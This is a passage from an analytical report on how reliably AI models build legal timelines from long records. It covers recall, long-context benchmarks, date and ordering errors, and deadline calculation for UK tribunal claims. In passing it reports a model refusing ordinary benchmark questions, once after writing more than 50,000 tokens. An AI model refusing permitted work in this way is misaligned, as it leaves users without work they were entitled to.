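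Human summaries also go out of date. One of the 2025 cases concerns a Palestinian woman whom immigration officers held in Texas. The human summary stops at 1 July, before the district judge had decided whether to follow a recommendation to release her. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both reported that on 16 July the judge sent the case back for a new recommendation. Including that ruling lowers the models' precision scores because it isn't in the human summary.

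Elaraby and Litman's second set of documents, 40 articles on computer graphics, shows how much scores depend on the way important arguments are identified. For the legal opinions, the important arguments were those in the human summary, so the human summaries scored about 98% almost by definition, and the best models scored about 70%. For the articles, readers had rated every sentence for importance. By that independent standard, the human summaries covered 81% to 84% of the important arguments and the best model about 80%. Elaraby and Litman attribute the wider gap in law to the sparseness of arguments, which make up only 8% of the text of a legal opinion but most of the text of a scientific article. The models also had a small advantage on the articles because their target length was that of the longest of three human summaries. The difference in standards and the sparseness of arguments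 probably both contribute to the gap. If so, a model that matches 48% of a human summary has not missed 52% of what matters in the case.

An independent standard could also make the models look worse, because the current comparison excludes facts that both the human writer and the model omitted, as well as facts in documents that the Clearinghouse's writer chose not to post.

### How old the figures are

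The newest systems that Dou and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, and Elaraby and Litman's models date from 2024. Models have improved quickly since, and a current one would very likely recover more. Still, there is some evidence that the general pattern has lasted. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026) found that human summaries were still more informative and faithful, though models were gaining on coherence and concision. Automatic checks can't yet replace a human standard, since the best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) caught barely more than a third of the AI-written clinical notes that had an omission. Rerunning the test on current models would not cost much, because Dou and colleagues released their code and data and spent only $1,800 on access to commercial models.

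## Why does a longer record make the errors worse?

Leading models can now find a single stated fact in several hundred thousand tokens of text almost every time. They are much less reliable when they have to collect every instance of something or combine facts from many places, and they get worse at this as the text grows. Building a timeline mostly requires collecting and combining. That weakness and the instruction to keep summaries short probably explain part of the drop in recall that Dou and colleagues measured on longer cases.

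### One fact or every fact

In early tests of long inputs, the model had to find one out-of-place sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text, the "haystack". As Roig (2025) points out in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, such a needle is easy to find because it doesn't belong, like a sentence about sandwiches in a pile of contracts. The one email that matters in a lawsuit is harder to find because it looks much like the thousand emails around it.

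RULER, a later benchmark, added tasks such as tracing variables and picking out the most frequent words. Leading models now do very well on it too. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on both RULER and OOLONG, a newer benchmark, giving it the full text. An OOLONG text contains many short items, which the model has to classify before answering questions about totals, particular users or dates.

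| Length of text (tokens) | GPT-5.4 on RULER (out of 100) | GPT-5.4 on OOLONG (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.4 | 71.8 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 66.6 |
| 40,000 | 95.4 | 60.0 |
| 80,000 | 95.4 | 53.9 |
| 160,000 | 92.9 | 55.6 |
| 320,000 | 95.4 | 47.9 |

Random guessing scores between 16 and 23 on OOLONG. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so the small rise at 160,000 tokens means little, but the almost steady loss of 24 points is probably real. That loss does not appear in the RULER scores, so a buyer who saw only those would conclude that GPT-5.4 reads 320,000 tokens as well as 10,000.

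The best models are also starting to solve harder needle tests, such as those that ask the model to reproduce a particular essay or poem from a long conversation containing many of them. The blogger Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and he thinks OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems of long inputs. Cheaper models do much worse. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that, on a test of this type, the budget model Luna scored 41.3% and Sol, the flagship model in the same family, scored 91.5%. A legal product that uses a budget model on long files could therefore fail even at finding single facts.

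Finding every match is a separate skill from finding one, and Jain and Velingker (2026) tested it in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. They gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for any run of five words that met certain spelling rules, then for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one, so the right answer was the same both times, but the second question required the model to rule out the rest of the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4 barely changed, from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 87% to 99%, but only because it had refused to answer some questions that asked for any run.

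The gap was bigger when the model had to keep track of something while it read. Opus 4.6 found a run of five words in alphabetical order 97% of the time, but identified the longest alphabetical run only 23% of the time. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 62% to 12%. Building a timeline requires something similar, since deciding which events are important means comparing each with all the others.

Models are improving at this kind of work. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 50% on OOLONG at 128,000 tokens when it came out in 2025. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 questions of that length. The newer GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

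### How fast accuracy falls

The largest test of length is Roig's (2026) *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which put 172 billion tokens through 35 models. A program filled a database with invented facts and then wrote documents from templates around them, so Roig knew every right answer in advance. Some questions needed only one document, others required the model to count, add up or compare facts scattered across many, and a third group asked about things the documents did not contain.

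All 35 models Roig tested were open, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Only 11 could take in 200,000 tokens: seven versions of Qwen3, two of Llama 4 and two of GLM. As the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the overall accuracy of these 11 fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points. GLM 4.6's fall from 93.3% to 37.7% raised that average, and the median loss was 20.8 points. Qwen3 Next 80B lost the least, at 11.2 points. These figures make the models look slightly better, because Roig reported each one at its best setting.

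As the record grew longer, accuracy fell most on questions that required combining documents. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 92.9% of single-document questions and 93.1% of combining questions, so a trial on a short file would not have revealed this weakness. At 200,000 tokens, it correctly answered 81.7% of single-document questions and 60.7% of combining questions.

Arithmetic explains part of that fall. A count is right only if the model handles every item correctly, and a larger collection holds more items. If a model handles each item correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a count of 10 items right 90% of the time, a count of 50 right 61% of the time and a count of 100 right 37% of the time. A timeline made by the same model would miss about one event in a hundred at any length, so scores on counting questions exaggerate how quickly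 the share of missing events grows. But arithmetic can't explain all of the fall, because Qwen3 Coder also lost 11 points on questions about a single document, which don't require counting.

Current commercial models also have trouble with long records, though the evidence is thinner. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses a benchmark from Wisedocs to measure how well they synthesise long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurance claims staff review. This task is closer to building a chronology than any word puzzle is. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate, at 43.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the best completeness score, at 64.8%. The headline scores do not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the medicine.

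### What goes wrong inside a long text

One explanation is that models have trouble with information in the middle of a long input, as researchers found in 2023. This "lost in the middle" effect seems to have faded, at least for finding a single fact. Jain and Velingker put the alphabetical run at a random place in each list, and Opus 4.6 missed three runs in a hundred, while a model that regularly overlooked the middle third would have missed about thirty.

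Models may still use some parts of a long input better than others. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they used their input unevenly and became less reliable as it grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving passages, so it benefits when customers distrust long inputs, and the models are now old. A direct test for timelines would move one material email to different places in the same record and measure how often it appears in the timeline.

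Better evidence points to competition among similar passages. Jain and Velingker scattered eight decoys through each list. Each decoy was a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 1%, GPT-5.4's from 62% to 0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 43% to 2%. When they put the same decoys next to the real run, the scores rose to 98%, 70% and 64% respectively. They suspect that a cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find and then examine closely.

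The effect was much milder in lists of words from real documents than in random strings of letters, which are an extreme case. In the real-document lists, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. Still, legal files are full of near-copies, such as successive drafts of a letter or six reminders about one meeting, and these are usually months apart. Grouping documents by thread or subject before the model reads them might help, since clustering raised all three models' scores on the real-document lists too.

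The number of items to check also matters, independently of the number of tokens. Jain and Velingker kept the list at 128,000 tokens but used shorter words, so it held 60,000 words instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4 dropped from 92% to 10%. Similarly, a phone's worth of one-line messages may be harder for a model than a few contracts of the same total length.

Models check their work by writing out intermediate steps, which uses up output. Most failures in these puzzles came from reaching the output limit, which was normally 16,000 tokens. Raising it to 128,000 took GPT-5.4 from 62% to 92% on the basic alphabetical task. A higher limit did not always help. When Jain and Velingker retried five questions on which Opus 4.6 had run out, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, it sometimes ran out again and sometimes wrote more than 50,000 tokens and then refused to answer. In their written reasoning, some open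 models found the right spot, expressed doubt about it and repeated one line over and over, while others copied out long stretches of the list.

Roig found similar loops when models answered questions about documents. They were most common at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. People often recommend this setting for factual work. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in a loop on 14% of questions at temperature zero and on 2% at the most random setting. At 32,000 tokens, hardly any model looped.

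### Cutting the record into pieces

Models also tend to pick out prominent facts, and a longer text contains more of them. Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, joined the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19 into increasingly long texts and asked five models to list every fact. The lists stayed more than 80% complete only when the text was under about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, with fairly complete lists on longer texts, but it had an advantage because it had drafted the answer key, which people then corrected.

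All five models missed more when they had to put each fact into a fixed form similar to a timeline entry, with a subject, a relationship, an object and start and end dates. Working from a single opening paragraph, GPT-4.1 captured 40.5% of the facts, and 17.6% with the correct dates. When Claude Sonnet 4 first rewrote the paragraph as a list of one-fact sentences, GPT-4.1's figures rose to 72.0% and 35.4%. Precision fell from 66.7% to 57.2% because the rewriting added plausible inferences that were not in the answer key.

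Lairgi and colleagues also ran the same request on the same paragraphs twice. Only about 21% of all the facts from the two runs appeared in both, and starting from one-fact sentences raised this to about 55%. Some of the mismatch may be differences in wording. Even so, two lawyers who run the same software on the same file could get noticeably different chronologies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are surely more complete, but a 400-token limit would be very restrictive for legal work because a record of 500,000 tokens would need to be split into 1,250 pieces.

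Splitting a record causes other problems besides separating an event from its date. A model that reads one short piece can't tell that a lunch between a manager and a job applicant matters if the evidence of favouritism is in another piece. Facts that seem minor in any one piece can also matter across the whole record. Sandlund trained a small Qwen model to hand stretches of text to copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and combine their answers. On RULER's common-words task, which asks for the words that occur most often, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to the way the model combined the copies' results, which lost information. A string of small payments to the same person could drop out of a timeline in the same way, if each copy left out the one payment in its piece as too minor to report.

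Models also lose information when they take notes on each piece. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, Tao An (2026) built two versions of a system that answers questions about long chat histories. One stored the conversations word for word in 512-character pieces. The other stored notes that GPT-4o-mini had made, each with a short quotation and sorted into types such as decisions, events and key facts. In both versions, a search picked the most relevant items and GPT-4o answered from them.

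The word-for-word version answered 43.9% of the questions correctly on one set of conversations, and the notes version 28.0%. On a second set the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. The gap was widest on questions about time, at 50.2% against 31.2%. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a programming assistant to "use type hints everywhere", and a summary records that the user prefers type hints. The summary omits "everywhere", and a word like that could decide a contract dispute.

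Notes did well when the facts fitted categories chosen in advance. On artificial conversations built that way, the notes version got 93% of the answers exactly right. Extraction is therefore probably safer for filing dates and judges' names than for loose evidence whose importance nobody has foreseen. Storing the notes alongside the original text did not detectably reduce accuracy. The word-for-word version was worse at declining to answer when the history held no answer. The models are from the GPT-4o generation, and a stronger note-taker would lose less, although the gap remained in a control test with a better one.

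A timeline is a set of extracted notes. If a lawyer relies on the timeline alone to answer later questions, or has a model write the summary from it, the answers and the summary will be missing whatever the extraction dropped. The software should keep the full text available.

### Reading it all, retrieving or searching

Software can give the model the whole record, retrieve a few passages that resemble the question, or let the model search repeatedly, choosing each query after seeing the last results. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 1,124 questions about 103 full-length novels, of which the English ones averaged more than 250,000 tokens. The retrieval method fetched three passages of 512 tokens, under 1% of an average English book. The searching method could do this up to eight times, covering at most about 5%.

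| Model | Retrieval | Step-by-step search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning) | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |

Claude Opus 4's last score is low because its window held 200,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues counted a book that didn't fit as a wrong answer. On books that fit each model's window, reading the whole text beat retrieval by an average of 10.9 points and step-by-step search by an average of 4.4. Search beat retrieval for almost every model. Length also made some models miss instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and o1 often failed to put their answers in the requested format, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always followed it. A model that misses a formatting instruction may also fail to label allegations as allegations.

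A model benefits from reading the full record only if it can handle the length. In Tao An's tests, GPT-4o scored higher with a full conversation of about 26,000 tokens (59.9%) than with retrieved pieces of it (43.9%). At about 115,000 tokens, the retrieved pieces led to a higher score than the full conversation (67.4% against 60.6%), although different graders marked those two results.

Both sets of questions suit retrieval better than a timeline does, because they specify what to search for. A lawyer who wants all the material events can't find them with a single query, since searching for complaints, for example, will not bring up the lunch with the job applicant.

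Working through the text in steps helps more clearly when the model has to gather and count. In *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on OOLONG when it read the whole text directly. It scored between 70% and 86% with four different harnesses, which are software that lets a model run tools and read a text in parts. The best of the four was mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding agent, which cost about 22 cents a question, against 69 cents for direct reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reproduces an earlier comparison in which GPT-5 scored 59% with the whole text and 72% with a coding agent. The advantage may come from code, which can go through every item without skipping any. Harnesses made less difference on LongBench v2, which mixes several kinds of question, and all five of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores there fell between 60% and 68%. A person or a model also still has to read an email to decide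 whether it records a material event.

Agents also make more errors as the material grows. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave them office tasks with simulated email, calendars and databases, and enlarged the contents while keeping the task the same. In one task, which is very like making a chronology, the agent must collect every final exam from course pages and emails and list them in a spreadsheet by start time, allowing for courses that have no exam. Across 15 such tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time with 8,000 tokens of material, 34% with 128,000 and 15% with 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72% to 21%. One missing exam fails the whole task, and a longer list gives more chances to miss one, so the lists were probably more accurate than these figures suggest. At 256,000 tokens, the material also no longer fitted in Opus 4.5's context window. Managing the context better,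 for example by having the agent call its tools from code, raised the scores substantially.

How the agents read the record is more worrying than their scores. Up to about 96,000 tokens, most of them used their tools more as the material grew. Beyond that, the number of tool calls levelled off, so they examined a shrinking share of the material. The finished spreadsheet can look just as tidy when the agent has examined less of the record. Comparing a log of the files the agent opened with a list of all the files in the record would at least show a lawyer which documents it never looked at.

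## How often are the dates and the order of events wrong?

Current models rarely put events in the wrong order when the record clearly dates each event, as the test by Li and colleagues showed. When models have to infer the order from the wording of a passage, the best score on an American test is about 85%. They are weakest at deciding which of several dates in a file belongs to the event that matters. There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for the dates in timelines of long, real records, and most of the evidence comes from short documents and narrow tasks.

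### How a date goes wrong

A file contains many more dates than events. A single letter may show when it was written, received and photocopied, as well as the dates of whatever it describes. Any of these can lead to date conflation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simpler, related error, which it calls over-extraction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 extracted data from cheques, they returned every string that looked like a date. *Skill*, Thomson Reuters' help page for the Timeline tool in its CoCounsel product, suggests that users tell the tool to ignore fax and photocopy dates.

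In an email thread, software can misdate a phrase such as "yesterday" by counting from the wrong message. Suppose that on 14 March a manager forwards a colleague's message of 6 March that reads "I warned him yesterday". The colleague gave the warning on 5 March, but software that counts back from the manager's email dates it to 13 March.

Other expressions give only a range of dates. A witness says that she complained on Monday 3 March 2025 and that her manager moved her to night shifts "the following week", which means some time from 10 to 16 March. If the timeline's date column has room for only one day, software that adds seven days will enter 10 March. Similarly, a meeting "in March 2025" can become a meeting on 1 March, which changes the order of events by placing it before the complaint, although no document says it came first.

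Confusing the order of day and month causes errors that are hard to notice. In Britain 03/04/2025 means 3 April, and in the United States it means 4 March. A date like 25/04/2025 can't be misread this way, because there is no 25th month. Swapping day and month turns only 132 of the 365 dates in a year, or 36%, into a different valid date. A program that assumes the wrong convention, but switches when a date is impossible, therefore gets about two thirds of the year's dates right.

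Confusing days with months causes smaller errors. By simple counting, thirty days from 28 February 2025 end on 30 March, while one month ends on 28 March. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) includes this confusion in a list of questions for checking dates that a model has extracted from a contract. Other questions on the list are whether the contract states the date or the model inferred it, and whether the model assumed a value that is merely common in such contracts.

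Merging events can also produce a wrong date. Say an employee receives a first written warning on 5 February and a final one on 19 February. If software treats the two as one event, the timeline may show the final warning on 5 February, two weeks early. Finally, the error may come from the software that turns the page into text. *ParseBench-2* (2026) classes a single changed digit in a number or date as a critical error.

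### One dismissal, two deadlines

A wrong date can decide a case. Suppose an employer writes to an employee on 3 March 2025, dismissing them with effect from 28 March. An employee who wanted to claim unfair dismissal in the UK had three months, beginning with the day the job ended. The first day counts, so lawyers call the limit "three months less a day". Leaving aside the rules on conciliation, the sum is:

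- from the end of the job: 28 March plus three months is 28 June, less a day is **27 June**
- from the letter: 3 March plus three months is 3 June, less a day is **2 June**

If the employee files a claim on 20 June, it is a week before the deadline. A lawyer relying on a timeline with the entry "3 March: employer dismisses employee" would think the claim was 18 days late, and might advise the employee to drop it. Checking the cited letter may not reveal the error, because the letter is dated 3 March and does announce the dismissal.

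The opposite mistake, treating the date of the last payment as the last day of work, is just as easy to make. If the employer had ended the job on the spot on 3 March and paid wages up to 28 March in place of notice, the deadline would be 2 June. A timeline with this mistake would make a late claim look timely.

The UK has since lengthened the limit from three months to six for claims over acts on or after 1 October 2026 (Stevens & Bolton, *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026*, 2026). The longer limit doesn't remove the problem, and the changeover makes it worse because the date also decides which limit applies. For a dismissal, that is the date of termination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. If a letter of 15 September 2026 ends a job on 12 October, the employee has until 11 April 2027 to claim. Software that mistook the letter's date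 for the termination date would apply the old three-month limit and give a deadline of 14 December 2026, almost four months too early.

### Putting events in order

Researchers have tested ordering more than dating, perhaps because it is easier to mark. *LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contains 512 questions based on US federal complaints in employment cases. Each question gave a passage of about 172 tokens and a statement that one event came before, after or at the same time as another. The model had to say whether the statement was true, so guessing would score about 50%.

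GPT-4 Turbo had the best result over all the questions, 77.6%. The paper's headline figure, 80.8%, covers only the 210 questions in which the passage states one event and implies the other. Models had particular trouble with paraphrased events and events in subordinate clauses, both common in legal writing. These models are now more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

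Cacioli, Cagliero and Tarasconi reran the test in 2026 in *Exploring In-Context Learning Strategies for Temporal Ordering of Legal Events*. Grok 4 scored highest, at 85.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached 84.3%, and GPT-5.2 reached 81.3%. Cacioli and colleagues measured their progress against the 80.8%, which understates it. Grok 4 scored almost eight points above the best earlier result on the full set. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference.

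Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. Barale and colleagues had a model draft the questions, then checked all of them by hand and found that 23% of the drafted labels were wrong. If they missed any wrong labels, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

Yes-or-no scores can also overstate a model's accuracy. Zhyrko and colleagues took 190 pairs of events from LexTime and asked about both possible orders of each pair, only one of which could be true. Two models, probably the small ones used in most of their tests, gave the same answer to both questions for 32% and 52% of the pairs. A model that agrees both that an appeal followed a settlement and that it preceded it gets one of the two answers right without knowing the order. Zhyrko and colleagues calculate that this inflated the two models' scores by 12 and 22 points.

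The near-perfect ordering scores come from questions that Li and colleagues built from 293 Chinese civil cases, using only events with a known day, at least one day apart. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash took the test with and without their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
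| Put four given events in order | 98.4% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Count the days between two events | 98.2% | 98.0% | 71.8% | 98.6% |
| Find the nearest event, or all events in a period | 84.7% | 86.2% | 74.2% | 88.7% |
| Decide whether a legal right has expired | 59.4% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 74.4% |

The task in the third row is the closest to building a timeline, and even the best model got about one question in nine wrong. Building a timeline is harder, because the software has to find the events itself rather than choose from listed options. The task also used court judgments, in which a judge has already put the facts in rough order. A question with several right answers probably counts as wrong if the model misses one of them, so the share of events missed may be smaller than the scores suggest.

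Gemini 3 Flash got 28% of day-counting problems wrong when it answered immediately and under 2% when it reasoned first. A lawyer who buys a timeline product usually can't tell which mode it runs in.

The gap between 98% here and 85% on LexTime is probably due mostly to missing dates. LexTime includes events that the passage only implies, and a model has to work out where they belong from words such as "after" and "following". Sun and colleagues, cited by Zhyrko and colleagues, found that ordering became much less accurate when relative expressions replaced explicit dates.

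### Letting code do the arithmetic

An obvious remedy is to have the model read the text and ordinary code do the counting. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko and colleagues tested this on UK tribunal deadlines.

In their system, a model reads a judgment and lists the dated facts and any links between them, such as one date falling a fixed period after another. From the relevant section of the statute, it extracts the length of the time limit and the event that starts it. A person confirms, once for each statute, how the law counts the days. Code then looks for the starting event among the facts of the case, calculates the deadline and prints it with every step. If it finds no match, or several matches with different dates, it gives no answer and prints the reason. The alternative was to give a model the same judgment and law and ask for everything in one response.

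The code also has to handle conciliation. An employee normally has to contact Acas, the UK's conciliation service, before making a claim, and the clock stops while Acas tries to settle the dispute. If the employee contacted Acas before the original deadline, they have at least one month to claim from the day Acas issues its certificate. Suppose the employee whose job ended on 28 March 2025 contacted Acas on 10 June and received the certificate on 1 July. The deadline is then 1 August. If the software counts from the letter of 3 March instead, it will put the original deadline at 2 June, treat the contact with Acas as too late, and leave out the extra time.

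The main test used seven rulings on lateness from six judgments of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, all from 2025 and 2026 and too recent for the models to have seen in training. Zhyrko and colleagues cut every sentence that revealed the deadline or the result. They also ran the code on facts that people had checked, to test its arithmetic.

| Method | Correct verdicts (in time or late) | Exact deadlines | Average error in the deadline |
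|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with facts checked by people | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| Gemma 4 (a small open model) | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |

Judges had stated a deadline in only two of the seven rulings, and the code had to match those. It failed on one ruling because the text left out the conciliation dates. Seven rulings are too few to estimate an error rate, as Zhyrko and colleagues acknowledge, but they show how the models fail.

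GPT-5.4 subtracted the extra day in all seven of its responses, but in two of them its working showed that the claim was late while its verdict called it timely. The three GPT models made this error in six of 21 responses, and none made the opposite error. The answer format may be partly responsible, because it required the verdict before the arithmetic. Asking for the verdict last would test this. A timeline or memo that shows only the conclusion would hide the contradiction.

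Zhyrko and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 six linked questions about each case in separate requests, such as what the deadline was and how many days late the claim was. The answers contradicted each other in four of the seven cases. When they asked all six questions in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but GPT-5.4 got four verdicts right instead of five. A lawyer therefore can't rely on a set of dates being correct because it is consistent.

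To get more cases, they moved the dismissal date in each of the seven rulings one day at a time, from 30 days before the point where a claim becomes late to 30 days after it. That produced 61 versions of each ruling, 427 in all. They used these versions to test Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that run on a local computer, but not GPT-5.4.

| | Gemma: model reads, code counts | Gemma: one direct answer | Llama: model reads, code counts | Llama: one direct answer |
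|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on cases that both methods answered | 90.2% | 61.2% | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| Correct, on all 427 cases | 60.4% | 64.6% | 33.5% | 60.2% |

With Gemma, the code gave no answer in 141 of the 427 cases, and the lower row counts each of these as an error. Which row matters depends on what happens when the code gives no answer. A lawyer who sees "two possible dismissal dates" can open the letter and choose in a few minutes, but for software that runs unattended, a missing answer is a failure. Combining the two methods might also help, since using Gemma's direct answers for those 141 cases would have brought the total to about 84% of all cases right.

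The direct answers also changed too often. As the dismissal date moves forward a day at a time, the correct verdict changes seven times, once per ruling. Gemma's direct verdicts changed 68 times, and the verdicts it reached through the code changed 24 times.

The 61 versions of each ruling are nearly identical, so the 427 versions amount to evidence from only seven cases. The same code also produced the answer key, so a mistake in how it applies the statute would not show up as an error. Its agreement with the judges' own deadlines makes such a mistake less likely.

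### Choosing the event to count from

The code reached the right verdict 98.3% of the time when Gemma found the right starting date, but 53.8% of the time, about chance, when Gemma found the wrong one. The errors therefore came almost entirely from choosing the wrong starting event, not from the arithmetic.

Often the model had found the date but the code could not recognise it. In the best run on the real rulings, a model extracted the correct starting date in six of the seven, but it labelled the fact "dismissal", while the statute uses the term "effective date of termination". Two models read the judgments both in full and with the cuts, and the code produced a verdict in 14 of the 28 runs. Twelve of the verdicts were correct, but only nine of those had the right number of days. In the other three, the claim was so clearly early or late that the wrong date did not change the verdict.

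In one of these three, the model mistook an internal grievance for the tribunal claim and so dated the claim 239 days too early. It also put the starting date 206 days too early. Its verdict was still right, so marking only the verdict would have missed both errors.

In another run, the model gave a dismissal date that the employee had argued for and the tribunal had rejected. The judgment contains that date, so checking whether it appears in the record would not catch the error. The software also used the wrong date with contracts. Where the text set a limit of 21 days from an agreement's entry into force, the software counted from the date of a letter. The model's reading of 41 contracts contained ten links between dates that code could calculate from. Zhyrko and colleagues checked all ten and found only three correct. In each of the three, a single sentence named both the period and the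 event that started it.

The date from which a deadline runs sometimes depends on a legal judgment. When an employer discriminates over a long period, a tribunal may treat the whole series as one continuing act and count from its end. In one of the rulings, all four models put that end 206 days away from the tribunal's date. The appeal judges said the tribunal's choice was open to it, so the models' reading is arguable too. In a case like this, a timeline that lists one date adopts one legal reading. Listing the candidate dates, with the deadline that follows from each, would leave the choice to the lawyer.

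Separating reading from counting helps only when the reading step extracts what the calculation needs. On LexTime's ordering questions, the system could answer only 18% to 28%, depending on the model, because it had usually extracted no link between the two events. When a legal professional tried the released tool on three Dutch and EU immigration documents, all 18 extracted entries were correct, but six legally relevant dates were missing. The tool's own check for missing dates caught two of the six. Those it missed included dates with only a month and a year, a second event on a day already in the list, and a date with the month in Dutch.

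### Scores for whole timelines

Few tests score a finished chronology. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published the best-known one in February 2025. Law firms supplied ten requests, each about a single document, along with the answers they expected. Vals AI split these answers into 118 checks, each for one date or important fact, and an LLM judge passed or failed each one.

Lawyers working without AI passed 80.2% of the checks, as did Harvey, a legal AI assistant. CoCounsel passed 78.0%, and Oliver, from a young company, Vecflow, passed 66.9%. The margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, so the gap between Harvey and CoCounsel is not meaningful. The lawyers were independent practitioners recruited by a legal services firm. They had two weeks and believed the work came from an ordinary client.

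A check could fail because the event was missing, the date was wrong or the description was too thin. Vals AI gives no separate figures for these, so the 80% is not an accuracy rate for dates. Tools that described each event more fully tended to do better. The checks also covered only what the law firms expected to see, so an invented entry would not have lowered a tool's score.

It is also a poor guide to a real dispute. Vals AI notes that lawyers in contested cases draw on a much larger and more varied set of documents. Even on a five-page decision of the US National Labor Relations Board, with ten facts to find, the average score was 78.2%. The two hardest requests had the lowest scores, and the three longest documents were all in the bottom four. This pattern is weak because there were only ten requests, but it agrees with the other evidence on length.

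The vendors could also withdraw their results before publication. vLex, whose product took part in other tasks, withdrew from this one, so the published scores may omit a weak result. At least one of the vendors was also a customer of Vals AI.

The tools date from 2024, and current ones are very likely better. Vals AI planned to repeat the study every year, but its next report, in October 2025, covered legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers' score probably still holds. Practitioners who had two weeks to work from one document missed about a fifth of what the law firms expected. Some of that is disagreement about how much detail a chronology needs, but it also means that a single lawyer's chronology is an unreliable standard for judging software.

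Thomson Reuters warns that CoCounsel's Timeline tool "generally errs on the side of being overinclusive" and that large document sets may produce entries unrelated to the request. For events close together in time, it adds that "as the request gets larger, it may be difficult to ensure accuracy", and recommends a narrower request. That advice helps only lawyers who already know which events they need. The page with these warnings includes no estimate of how many entries are wrong or missing.

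### When a score measures wording

High scores on some timeline tests are weak evidence that the dates are right. Tummepalli and Anish report an F1 of 0.8751 for their system for Indian judgments. That figure comes from BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word, so it is not the percentage of events the system got right. "The court heard the appeal on 3 March" and "The court heard the appeal on 28 March" are very close by that measure. One of their models graded each draft for the accuracy of its dates, but they did not report how many dates matched the answer key.

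They also report that GPT-4 preferred summaries written from timelines to those written from the full judgments in up to 75% of cases. These were the perfect timelines from the answer key. The result suggests that a correct timeline is useful, but it doesn't show whether one with the system's own mistakes would be.

Police and security investigators build timelines from computer activity logs. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025), in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, gave GPT-4o about 2,000 lines of a log from a Windows computer and asked it, among other tasks, to turn the low-level entries into events such as a web search or a shutdown. They scored the results with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that two texts share.

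On its own, GPT-4o averaged 0.134 out of 1 when it had to find one kind of event. With a ready-made program it scored 1.000, which mostly shows that it could run the program. When it had to find every kind of event with the same program, its score fell to 0.775. The events were right, but some in the middle of the file were out of order, and both scoring measures are sensitive to order. Sorting the file would have fixed this. In a simpler search task, extra spaces and missing commas lowered the BLEU score.

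Studiawan and colleagues point out that "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000" would score badly against each other although they carry the same information. For dates the opposite problem is worse. Suppose the answer key has the entry "28 March 2025: employment ends". The simplest version of ROUGE asks what share of those five words also appears in the software's entry:

| Software's entry | Right date? | Words matched |
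|---|---|---|
| "Claimant leaves the company on 28 March 2025" | Yes | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| "3 March 2025: employment ends" | No | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The wrong entry scores higher, and in the dismissal case that entry would make the claim look late. A more useful score would first match each entry to an event and then compare the two dates as calendar days, as Zhyrko and colleagues did with their deadlines. The entry above would then count as 25 days too early.

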